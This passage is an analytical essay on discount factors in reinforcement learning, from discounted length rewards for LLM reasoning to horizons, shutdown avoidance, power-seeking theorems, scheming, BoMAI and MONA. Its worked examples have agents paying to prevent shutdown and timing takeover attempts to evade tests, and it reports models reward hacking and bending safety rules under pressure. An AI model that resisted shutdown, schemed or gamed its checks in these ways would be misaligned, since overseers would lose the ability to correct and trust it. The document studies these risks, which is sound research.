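As γ approaches 1, the accuracy p again comes first, and the length L matters only between policies with equal accuracy. Their theorem states that every Blackwell optimal policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers. The result also holds when the model is restricted to a set of policies, as long as that set has a Blackwell optimal policy, which every finite set does.

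The theorem gives no reason for wrong answers to become shorter, because L measures only the length of correct answers and a wrong answer earns 0 at any length. The claim that accuracy and brevity do not conflict also holds only when comparing policies that are exactly equally accurate. If 1,000 extra tokens raise the chance of a correct answer by a hundredth of a percentage point, the Blackwell optimal policy uses them.

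A γ that is too low makes the model trade accuracy for speed. In an example from the paper, an agent can follow a route that always succeeds in three or four steps, or make a two-step guess that sometimes fails. If the reliable route takes four steps 10% of the time and the guess succeeds 90% of the time, the agent guesses whenever γ is below about 0.908. For language models the threshold is much nearer to 1 because answers are longer. A policy that is right 90% of the time in 200 tokens has a higher discounted return than one that is right 91% of the time in 300 tokens unless γ is above about 0.99989.

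Ayoub and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the threshold for models that always pick their most likely next token. The bound depends on the number of states, and every possible token sequence is a state, so it is too close to 1 to guide the choice of γ. They instead choose γ by experiment, lowering it as far as they can without accuracy on the training problems falling below that of a model trained without discounting.

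Their training method differs from plain discounting in three ways. First, as mentioned earlier, it discounts only the reward for correctness, and only by the number of reasoning tokens. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, and models sometimes left out formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. Second, the method penalises the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself. They warn that without this penalty, a model can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. Third, because discounted models write less, the method adjusts the number of sampled answers where necessary so that the discounted and undiscounted models train on similar amounts of text.

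Four models were trained with GRPO, with and without discounting. The table gives some of the results, with lengths in tokens. AIME 2025 and OLYMPIAD are sets of competition problems.

| Model | Test | Accuracy without discounting | Accuracy with discounting | Length without discounting | Length with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
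| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00% | 19.33% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.00% | 10.67% | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.13% | 34.76% | 798 | 684 |

Answers became shorter in all 12 reported combinations of model and test, by 13% to 43%. Accuracy fell in three of the 12, by at most 1.2 points. The GSM8K and MATH figures are the most reliable because they average three training runs with ten evaluations each. The accuracy gains on competition problems are weaker evidence that brevity helps, since AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. Selecting γ also accounts for part of the agreement in accuracy, although γ was selected on training problems and the table reports separate evaluations.

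A further experiment varied γ for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, on GSM8K. Lower values reliably shortened its answers but could also reduce its accuracy, as the theory predicts. All of these models wrote fairly short answers, capped at 4,096 tokens or fewer, so a γ that suits them may be too low for models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens.

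## What an agent's horizon implies for power-seeking and shutdown

A Blackwell optimal agent will accept any finite loss of reward to get a higher long-run average reward. This matters for a well-known argument in AI safety that capable AI agents will tend to gather resources and resist shutdown, whatever their goals are. The argument works only for agents that value later effects enough to give up reward for them now.

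### The argument and its premise about time

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's widely cited 2012 version of the argument is that some things, such as staying in operation and having money or computing power, help with almost any goal, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Researchers call this claim instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) groups many of these things as forms of power, which an agent loses if it stops running.

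Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that versions of the argument often run together:

- Power would make most goals easier to achieve.
- Most intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Each claim is harder to establish than the last. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

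Getting from the first claim to the second also requires a premise about time. Gaining power requires something now, such as effort, risk or lost reward, and brings benefits later. An agent with γ = 0 never accepts that trade. A goal's content can also rule it out. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) contrasts an open-ended goal such as "maximize pleasure" with a closed-ended one such as "have fun tonight". Savings that mature next year don't help an agent have fun tonight, however patient it is.

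### A shutdown at step 100

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, and its operators will switch it off for good at step 100, so that it earns nothing from then on. It can prevent this by paying 5 now. The rewards it would save are worth

γ^100 + γ^101 + γ^102 + … = γ^100/(1−γ),

which exceeds 5 when γ is above about 0.978. The effective horizon at that point is only 46 steps. An agent can therefore pay to prevent a shutdown that lies more than two horizons away, because it stands to lose an endless stream of rewards.

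| γ | Value now of preventing the shutdown at step 100 | Longest notice at which the agent would pay 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0003 | 6 steps |
| 0.95 | 0.12 | 27 steps |
| 0.99 | 36.6 | 298 steps |
| 0.999 | 905 | 5,295 steps |

At step 0, the agent with γ = 0.9 would not give up even a thousandth of a unit to avoid the shutdown. But if the offer is still open at step 94, its future is worth 0.9^6/0.1, or about 5.3, so it gives up the 5 units. The short horizon has only delayed its resistance. An agent refuses the offer at every stage only if γ is below 5/6, because then its future is worth less than 5 even one step before the shutdown. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the user benedelman asked how a different kind of short-sighted AI could fail to plan ahead to disempower humans and yet do it when it had the chance. The agent with γ = 0.9 shows one way this can happen.

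A patient agent should also wait if the amount of reward it must give up to act will stay the same. At γ = 0.99, giving up 5 units of reward at step 99 lowers the discounted return by only 1.85. Patience affects the decision when the chance to act may disappear. If the agent can act only at step 0, it does so with γ = 0.99 but not with γ = 0.9.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step while it runs and 0 after shutdown. If it maximises average reward, it would give up a one-off reward of 5 or 5 million to avoid shutdown, or even 0.9 per step forever. A Blackwell optimal agent would do the same, but it would choose the method that loses the least reward. The two agents also differ if they can only postpone shutdown, say from step 100 to step 1,000,000. The average-reward agent is indifferent because its long-run average is 0 either way, while the Blackwell optimal agent would give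 up any amount below 999,900, the extra reward it would collect.

This depends on what the agent earns before and after shutdown. If it earned −1 per step before shutdown and 0 after, it would give up reward to make its operators switch it off. If it earned 1 per step both before and after, it would give up nothing to prevent shutdown at any γ. Thornley (2024) proves more generally in *The Shutdown Problem* that, under a few conditions that look harmless, an agent will often try to control whether its shutdown button gets pressed, even at some sacrifice, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more.

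### A constant risk of shutdown

Operators may not announce a shutdown date. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an agent that receives a reward of 1 per step and faces a probability p of shutdown at every step. The agent can comply or seize control. Seizing control permanently removes the risk, but the agent gives up one step's reward and incurs a penalty C. Complying is worth 1/(1−γ(1−p)), and seizing control is worth γ/(1−γ) − C.

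If C is 0, the agent seizes control when γ is above 1/(1+√p). For a 1% risk of shutdown per step, this threshold is about 0.909, an effective horizon of 11 steps, although the operators would take 100 steps on average to switch the agent off. An agent with γ = 0.99 would give up as much as 48.75 in reward to remove the same risk. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, the limit is about 3.74. With γ = 0.5, the agent complies even if the risk is 50% and C is 0.

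Saklakov assumes that an attempt always succeeds. If a failed attempt instead leads to immediate shutdown, then with a 1% risk and C = 0, an agent with γ = 0.99 needs a chance of success above 51%, while one with γ = 0.999 needs only about 9%. The more patient agent accepts a lower chance of success because the risk of shutdown limits the value of complying to 100, while the value of lasting control keeps growing as γ rises.

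### What the power-seeking theorems prove

These examples start from a known reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what optimal agents tend to do when the reward could be almost anything. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) E[ V*(s) − R(s) ],

where V*(s) is the value of the best policy starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is an average over possible reward functions. They subtract R(s) because the agent cannot change where it already is. The factor in front turns the remaining value into a reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

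Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state it can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average reward. If the agent can either stay where it is forever or move to one other state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two rewards. With three such options, its power is 3/4.

Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by taking a reward function and reassigning its rewards among the states in every possible way, which produces a family of reward functions. A claim holds for most reward functions if, in every such family, at least as many members support it as contradict it. Suppose the agent can end up in one of three states, including shutdown, and a single state gives a reward of 1 forever while the other two give 0. Staying on is then better under two of the three possible assignments, and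 with 1,000 end states it is better under 999 of 1,000.

Some of the theorems hold for every γ, but they require the options that follow one action to include a full copy of those that follow another, with the same timing. Turner and colleagues describe this condition as hard to satisfy. Their main result about shutdown instead assumes that the agent maximises average reward, so only the states where it finally settles matter. If such an agent could settle in several states, then for any one of them, it settles elsewhere under most reward functions. This applies to the shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, so under most reward functions it avoids being shut down.

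A small example shows how the tendency depends on γ. The agent can shut down at once or walk along a corridor to a junction with nine exits, each leading to a state where it stays forever. All rewards are random, as before. The best of nine random rewards averages 0.9, while shutdown and each corridor state average 0.5. If the corridor is d steps long, shutdown is the best choice with probability 0.5 − 0.4γ^d.

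| γ | Shutdown is best, corridor of 1 step | Shutdown is best, corridor of 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 14% |
| limit as γ → 1 | 10% | 10% |

An agent whose horizon is much shorter than the corridor gains almost nothing from the exits, so it has no particular reason to avoid shutdown.

Turner and colleagues prove that power varies continuously up to γ = 1, so an action that strictly increases power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave the corresponding result about which actions are optimal to future work. They conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is near 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Gaining power is not always optimal. In one of their examples, the action that leads to the more powerful state is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most reward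 functions.

The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and Turner and colleagues caution that they do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. Saklakov cites the theorems as showing that an optimal agent avoids shutdown for almost all reward functions, but "most" in the theorems means only at least half of each family of reward functions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also warns against reading "most" as "all". It reports that Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended the analysis in 2023 to goals that an agent learns in training, and that Turner has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward.

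### Counting reward functions

Thorstad objects to drawing conclusions from how many reward functions favour an action. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 90 states and the corridor still leads to nine exits, about 91% of randomly drawn reward functions make Dreamland the best place for a perfectly patient agent to settle. If real agents would go there, operators could make them harmless by building a Dreamland. If agents would instead treat all of Dreamland's states as much the same, the number of states does not predict what they will do.

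This is a strong objection to using the theorems as evidence about real systems, because there is no natural way to count their states. Thorstad adds that we learn little about how an agent with its actual rewards will behave by reassigning those rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than choose one at random. But the objection does not affect the example of the shutdown at step 100, where the reward is given.

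Thorstad also points out that avoiding shutdown is different from disempowering humanity. An agent could resist shutdown to save whales, for example. To conclude that an agent would disempower humanity, one must also argue that it would find human control threatening enough, or human resources valuable enough, to make it take over.

Tarsney objects that the existing theorems assume a discounted sum of separate rewards. He instead models agents with randomly generated preferences over the final outcomes of a decision tree, who do not care how long an outcome takes to arrive. This avoids choosing a γ but assumes the agents are patient. He concludes that power is in some sense a convergent goal, but that many pairs of options cannot be ranked by how much power they give. The idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

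### Short horizons and early action

If the danger depends on patience, an impatient AI might be safer. The forum post *Two stupid AI alignment ideas* suggests testing AI systems with extremely high discount rates. The table for the shutdown at step 100 supports the idea up to a point, since the agent with γ = 0.9 ignores that shutdown. But a horizon that is short in steps may still be long in time. If each step is a year-long project, γ = 0.9 gives an effective horizon of ten years. Large rewards can also outweigh steep discounting. The same agent would give up 5 units of reward at step 0 to avoid the shutdown if it received 19,000 per step instead of 1.

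The form of the discounting matters too. *Two stupid AI alignment ideas* describes an agent that gives rewards a weight of 1 now, 0.1 at the next step and 0.09 at the step after. Like the hyperbolic chooser described earlier, it will change its mind as rewards draw near, so an AI that discounted this way and could modify itself would want to commit to its plans in advance, as Strotz's savers did by locking away their money. If it fixed its original weights to calendar dates, it would become much more patient, because one step later it would value the following step at 0.9 of the current one instead of 0.1.

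The threat of shutdown is also a weak deterrent for a short-sighted agent, because the agent gives little weight to the future rewards it would lose. Suppose an agent can either earn 1 safely at each step or gamble. Half the time the gamble pays 3 and the agent carries on, and half the time it pays nothing and the agent shuts down for good. An agent with γ below 0.5 gambles every time, and more patient agents take the safe reward. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) finds a similar pattern in agents that can run out of resources. Their best policy can be risk-seeking over a short horizon and risk-neutral or risk-averse over a longer one.

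Impatience can also make an agent act sooner. *Why wait?* (2026) describes waiting as a trade-off between a reward that typically grows with delay and a discount function that shrinks. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step while it complies. It has one chance to seize control, after which it earns 20 per step if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Its probability of success starts at 0 and rises by one percentage point per step. Once the probability is above 5%, trying at once is better than never trying, whatever γ is, because the gain and the loss both begin immediately and last forever.

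The value of γ then determines when the agent tries. At γ = 0.9, the best time is after about 15 steps, with a 15% chance of success. At γ = 0.99, the agent waits all 100 steps, when success is certain. The impatient agent is dangerous sooner, but it fails 85% of the time, and a failed attempt warns its operators, while the patient agent gives them no warning.

A patient agent may still have reasons to hurry. The forum post *Can the AI afford to wait?* points out that further training might change an AI's goals, or its developers might replace it with a newer model. If the agent with γ = 0.99 faces a 10% chance of replacement at every step until it seizes control, its best time to try falls from 100 steps to 9, which is earlier than for the impatient agent that faces no such threat. One reply to the post argued that an AI weaker than the rest of the world combined would be more likely to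 trade, negotiate or argue for its goals than to attempt a takeover. Another doubted that early systems would reason well about whether to wait.

*MONA* (2025) notes that an agent that optimises over a limited number of steps may still carry out a longer exploit by accident, if the set-up happens to be rewarded within that limit. The paper describes this as much less dangerous than deliberately searching for the exploit.

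### Impatience in language models

Experiments have measured language models' impatience directly by offering them money. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve fitted the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, and better than an exponential one, as it does for most people. *EconEvals* (2025) found that the models it tested tended to demand the highest interest rates for a one-month delay. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the least patient at that delay. In one of 20 trials it took $100 now over $105 in a month, passing up a return equivalent to about 80% a year.

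These answers are weak evidence about how far ahead a model plans. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model asked to explain such choices replied that it had no use for money and had imitated typical human decisions. That explanation may be unreliable, but a model trained on text about human impatience can reproduce it without having a short horizon. A model can also give impatient answers about money while working steadily through a long task.

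Agents' behavior under deadlines is more relevant to safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether agents choose unsafe options under six kinds of pressure. One is time pressure, applied through messages about how close the deadline is and the consequences of delay. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that as an agent's options run out and the consequences of failure grow, it may start to reinterpret safety rules or give them less weight to keep its task moving, without being told to. The effect shows that a system can become more dangerous when it has little time left, but not that the model has a low γ. As the paper stresses, such pressure is a feature of the situation and not a psychological state of the model.

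### Restricting long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose legal limits based on an agent's planning horizon. They argue that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive humans and escape their control, and that testing is unlikely to reveal this in sufficiently capable ones. They conclude that governments should not permit developers to build such agents, should strictly control the resources needed to build them, and should make reporting mandatory.

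The example of the agent with one chance to seize control supports their point about testing. A 30-step test would catch the agent with γ = 0.9, which tries to seize control after about 15 steps, but not the one with γ = 0.99, which complies for 100 steps. Making a patient agent believe that its developers are about to replace it might expose it sooner, but only if it did not recognise the test.

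It is hard to decide which agents the ban should cover. Controls on resources would have to target something officials can measure, such as the computing power used in training. *Position* (2025) argues that this is a poor measure when much of a system's ability comes from computation it does while running. The paper proposes regulating agents by their autonomous action sequences, or how far they operate on their own. Autonomy is easier to observe than γ, but it is a different property, since an agent with a short horizon can work unsupervised for a week and one with a long horizon can advance its plan through many short tasks.

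There is also no natural cut-off for γ. In the example of the shutdown at step 100, the threshold is 0.978 if preventing the shutdown means giving up 5 units of reward, but it would change with that amount, the date of the shutdown and the length of a step. Regulators would also need to know whether the γ used in training describes the finished system's horizon.

A ban would also make agents less useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists limited planning horizons among its possible safety measures, but says that short-sighted training reduces performance. The loss would presumably be greatest on projects that require sacrifices now for results much later. Thornley's theorems suggest that this conflict between safety and usefulness is hard to avoid, since the patience that makes an agent useful for such projects also makes it willing to give up more to control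 its shutdown button. Readers who accept Thorstad's objections may think that the evidence does not justify the loss of performance.

Even a perfectly enforced ban on long-term planning agents would still allow some dangerous agents. The agent with γ = 0.9 would not count as a long-term planner under any reasonable test, but it would give up reward to stop its operators at step 94.

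## Whether short-horizon training produces myopic agents

Banning long-term planning agents, or building only short-sighted ones, assumes that developers can decide how far ahead a system looks. Developers directly control the training process, but a trained system may end up with aims that extend further ahead than intended. Researchers call an agent myopic if effects beyond some short horizon do not influence its choices, but they disagree about which horizon the term refers to.

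### Four things called a horizon

- The discount factor γ used in training sets how much credit an action gets for later rewards.
- The episode is the stretch of interaction over which training adds rewards together.
- The reach of a system's aims is how far in the future the outcomes lie that it tries to bring about.
- The task horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the system can complete.

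Each can change while the other three stay the same. The effective horizon is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99, but in the earlier choice between two loops, programs trained with either value learn to go right every time.

Suppose a chatbot's developers join ten unrelated conversations into one episode with γ = 1 and change nothing else. What the chatbot does in one conversation doesn't affect its reward in the others, so training favours the same replies as before.

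Two programs can also differ only in their aims. Suppose a game gives a reward for each gold coin. One program learns to aim for as many coins as possible before the game ends, and another for as many as possible over the coming year. If nothing they do in the game affects the supply of coins afterwards, they play the same way and earn the same reward.

Giving a trained model a file for keeping notes may lengthen its task horizon without any new training. A model that could manage only work that takes a person an hour might then complete a project that takes a person a week.

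### The argument for indifference

Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when high reward follows them within the episode. Effects that come after the episode don't change an action's score. The argument for short-horizon training is that the trained system will therefore be indifferent to those effects and will give up nothing to bring them about.

Suppose an action loses 1 point in this episode and gains 10 in the next. Training on the sum of both episodes scores the action +9, but training on each episode separately scores it −1 and discourages it. Similarly, the agent in the previous section that could give up 5 points to prevent a shutdown at step 100 would learn not to do so if its episodes ended at step 50.

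The argument works only if no part of the training process rewards effects beyond the episode, the system has accurate beliefs about what can affect its reward, and it does not come to care about later effects that training never rewarded.

### Incentives that leak across episodes

Training can reward later effects even when γ is 0. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next.

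| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating is the better policy for any γ above 0.5. At γ = 0 the program should always defect, and it almost always did when trained with ordinary learning methods.

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which tunes a learning program's settings by training many copies at once, scoring them at intervals and replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The score was only the reward in the last round of each interval, but a program that usually cooperates has probably cooperated in the round before. If it cooperates 90% of the time, its expected reward in any round is −0.05, compared with −0.45 for a program that cooperates 10% of the time. Selection therefore favoured cooperators, and large populations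 often learned to cooperate, even when selection happened after every round.

Q-learning with γ = 0 also cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, without any selection. The program could not observe its previous move and usually repeated it. Its estimate for defecting therefore came mostly from rounds after a defection, when the reward for defecting is −0.5, and its estimate for cooperating came mostly from rounds after cooperation, when the reward for cooperating is 0. This kept the two estimates close, so the program did not settle on defecting.

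In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith handles such cases by defining the "incentivized episode" as the period over which training actively punishes a model for not optimising. Training therefore does not directly push the model to care about anything after that period. But developers must find out how long the period is, and it may be longer than the unit they call an episode. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, the learning rule counted only one round, but population-based training also rewarded the effects of earlier rounds.

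To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues moved each program to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another program benefited from its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although it still reached 20% in a population of ten with selection after every round.

The remedy did not work well in a simulated news service. Krueger and colleagues programmed the simulated users to become more interested in the topics of articles they were shown, and to return more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. With population-based training, the recommender's predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Because the effects on users were built into the simulation, the experiment does not measure how strong they are in real services. It shows that choosing between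 versions of a program can reward effects that the program's learning rule ignores. For example, a company that trains a chatbot on single replies, but keeps whichever version brings the most users back next month, rewards effects a month away.

### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposed tying the end of the episode to a physical barrier. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining rewards are 0.

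BoMAI maximises its total reward for the current episode, with no discounting. It can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, and by then it has received all its rewards for that episode. Gaining power outside the room would therefore not increase that total.

However, BoMAI acts on its beliefs about its situation, which it has to form from experience. If it has always received exactly the reward that the operator typed, its experience fits two theories equally well. Its reward could be the number the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory. If it believed the second theory, it might try to trick the operator into having someone alter the memory after the operator leaves the room.

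To steer BoMAI away from such theories, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter penalise each theory for the memory it needs to predict rewards during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies the theory's initial weight by β, a number below 1. A theory in which outside events affect current rewards must track the outside world during the episode, which should take more memory. With β = 0.1, ten extra units reduce a theory's initial weight by a factor of ten billion.

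"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" proves that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless theories approaches 1. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate harmful theory needs more memory than a true one. As indirect evidence for this assumption, the paper reports that successful programs on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. The guarantee covers only the long run, so BoMAI could use a harmful theory early on, when it has little data.

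BoMAI also has an incentive to give answers that seem correct to the operator, even if they are wrong. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter consider this a safe kind of failure because people can correct it by trial and error, for example by asking in the next episode for the best argument against a proposal.

BoMAI provably eventually collects at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes when BoMAI expects to learn a lot. But BoMAI has to consider an enormous range of possible worlds, so nobody can run it in practice. An extended version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), presents the design as a guide for practical systems that have yet to be developed.

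### Aims that go beyond the episode

BoMAI's algorithm calculates the actions with the highest expected reward for the episode, whereas a neural network has no such explicit aim. "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, explains that training selects a network for how it behaves, and that the network may learn to pursue an objective that differs from the one its developers used in training.

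Carlsmith gives the example of a model rewarded for collecting gold coins in places where nothing else is gold. It may learn to want gold things in general, and will then go for gold cupcakes if they are easier to get. Similarly, a model rewarded for coins collected within each episode may learn to want coins at any date. If no episode offers a choice between coins during it and coins after it, this aim earns the same reward as wanting only coins within the episode, so training does not favour the shorter-term aim.

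Developers can include choices in training that trade a gain in the current episode for a larger gain in a later one. Suppose a model can give up 1 coin now to start a later episode with 10. If training rewards only the coins collected in the current episode, a model that wants coins at any date will earn less reward than one that wants them only in the current episode, so training will tend to remove the longer-term goal.

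This correction may stop working once the model understands that it is in training. If it wants as many coins as possible in the long run, it may realise that training will change its aim if it takes the deal. It can take the 1 coin now, earn full reward and keep its aim for later. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it does this as part of a strategy to gain power for itself or other AIs. To scheme, a model must understand its situation, care about what happens after the episode, and believe that earning reward now will serve those later aims. Hubinger and colleagues also hold that this kind of deception requires an objective that extends beyond the model's next update. If short-horizon training made models indifferent to later effects, it would therefore prevent scheming.

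A model that cares only about the current episode could still be dangerous. Carlsmith expects that it might try to seize control of the process that assigns its reward, and in a long episode it could have time to pretend to be well behaved first. He worries less about such a model than about schemers because it is easier to test. If developers put it in an episode where bad behaviour really earns reward, and it knows this, it will behave badly, whereas a schemer has a reason to hold back.

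Carlsmith's case rests on arguments, and he calls for more data on how models that learn to seek reward behave in new situations. The gold coin example shows that aims beyond the episode can survive training, but not how often they would arise.

### Approval instead of long-range rewards

An agent with γ = 0 is of little use for projects that pay off later, unless it gets some signal of which steps will help. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose including in each step's reward an overseer's judgment of how useful that step will be. The overseer has to make this judgment without seeing the step's results.

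MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an agent earns high reward through an undesired plan that depends on at least two steps working together. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the current ones.

Researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, giving both the same rewards for each step. In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash writes test cases for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The model earns reward for correct tests, however little they check. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on better, held-out tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the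 code did better on the held-out tests.

In the second environment, the model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan using only the rewritten text. Another model penalises any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the penalty but scored higher than it could have without using nationality, because it had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, its score dropped sharply. With MONA, the model scored about as high as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference.

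The third environment is a grid where an agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both, which increases its total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. With MONA and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box, while agents that optimised over more steps learned to block the camera. With less accurate approval, the agent needed to optimise over more steps to do the task well, but it could still do so at some horizon without blocking the camera.

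The overseer must not base approval on actual results. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed model make the final decision and used the reward it earned as the approval. The model in training quickly learned to write summaries whose tone influenced that decision, so nationality affected the outcome again.

MONA cannot prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming environment, the model could still write code that simply returns the expected answer to each test. MONA also cannot teach strategies whose value the overseer does not recognise, such as Move 37 in AlphaGo's 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol, which experts at first thought was a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems because they think the risks from these systems are limited and developers can probably still detect and correct reward hacking before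 it causes catastrophic harm.

Both language model environments have only two steps and were set up so that a hack would earn a higher reward. They provide good evidence that MONA can remove a known incentive, but little evidence about how much it would reduce performance on long projects. MONA also does not guarantee that a model will never pursue a long plan, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, since the model could acquire that tendency in some other way.

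### Whether approval brings the long horizon back

Some critics doubt that myopic training achieves much, including Richard Ngo in a 2020 article that *MONA* cites. One objection is mathematical. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in state s. For any γ below 1, the reward

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ E[ max_a′ M(s′, a′) ]

makes M the optimal discounted value of each action. Pitis used the same construction to find rewards with a constant γ for the agent on the cliff. So for every myopic training scheme there is a long-horizon one with the same best policy, and if planning ahead helps a system do well under one, it helps under the other.

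In the example of the shutdown at step 100, suppose the overseer rates each action by its true value at γ = 0.99. Giving up 5 units of reward to prevent the shutdown will get a rating 31.6 higher than not doing so, so an agent that learns from these ratings with γ = 0 will learn to prevent the shutdown.

Defenders of myopic training reply that a real overseer would not rate actions this way. Someone who saw an agent tampering with its off switch would disapprove, whatever rewards might follow. They also argue that mistakes in approval are less dangerous than mistakes in reward. If one final state wrongly earns a high reward, ordinary training can find any route to it, even one nobody imagined. With approval-based training, a harmful plan is reinforced only if the overseer approves every step.

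Suppose a plan has ten harmful steps and the overseer has a 10% chance of wrongly approving each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of approving all ten is one in ten billion. But if the overseer judges every step using the same mistaken prediction of where the plan leads, a single error could lead it to approve all ten. The strength of this reply therefore depends on whether overseers can judge actions without simply predicting their consequences.

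Critics also point out that approval leaves overseers with the hardest part of the job, which is predicting whether a decision today will turn out well months later. In ordinary training, they only need to recognise a good result when they see it. For a capable system, they may need to anticipate its later actions in detail, and those actions might include producing material designed to manipulate them. The loan experiment with the fixed model is a small example of how such influence can return. Supporters hope that help from other AI systems will make overseers capable enough.

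Both sides accept that myopic training does not necessarily make a system think only one step ahead. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models learn to predict one token at a time but can still write coherent paragraphs.

### Choices between sooner and later rewards

Training settings do not determine how far into the future a system's aims extend, so researchers might try to measure this directly. The usual method is to offer a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, as in the language-model experiments in the previous section. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) argues that a forced choice between two options separates preference from effort, attention and planning. Because the answer is a single token, it is also easier to study how the model produces it. The paper predicts that the model will choose the option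 with the higher discounted reward.

If a model discounts future payments, a larger later payment should make it more willing to wait. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested this by offering models amounts such as $11 to $24 sooner or about $25 later, with a range of larger sums and delays. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern. If a model waits for an extra 20% but refuses to wait just as long for an extra 40%, no set of discount weights, exponential or hyperbolic, can explain its choices. GPT-4o's choices in the *Utility Engineering* experiment did fit a hyperbolic curve closely, so the results may depend on the model or on how researchers ask the question.

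Models may also recognise the test. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, one model was choosing between 20 cents in four weeks and a sooner payment that fell step by step from 20 cents to 13. It identified the questions as a classic discounting experiment, mentioned the economist David Laibson, and said it had imitated human decisions.

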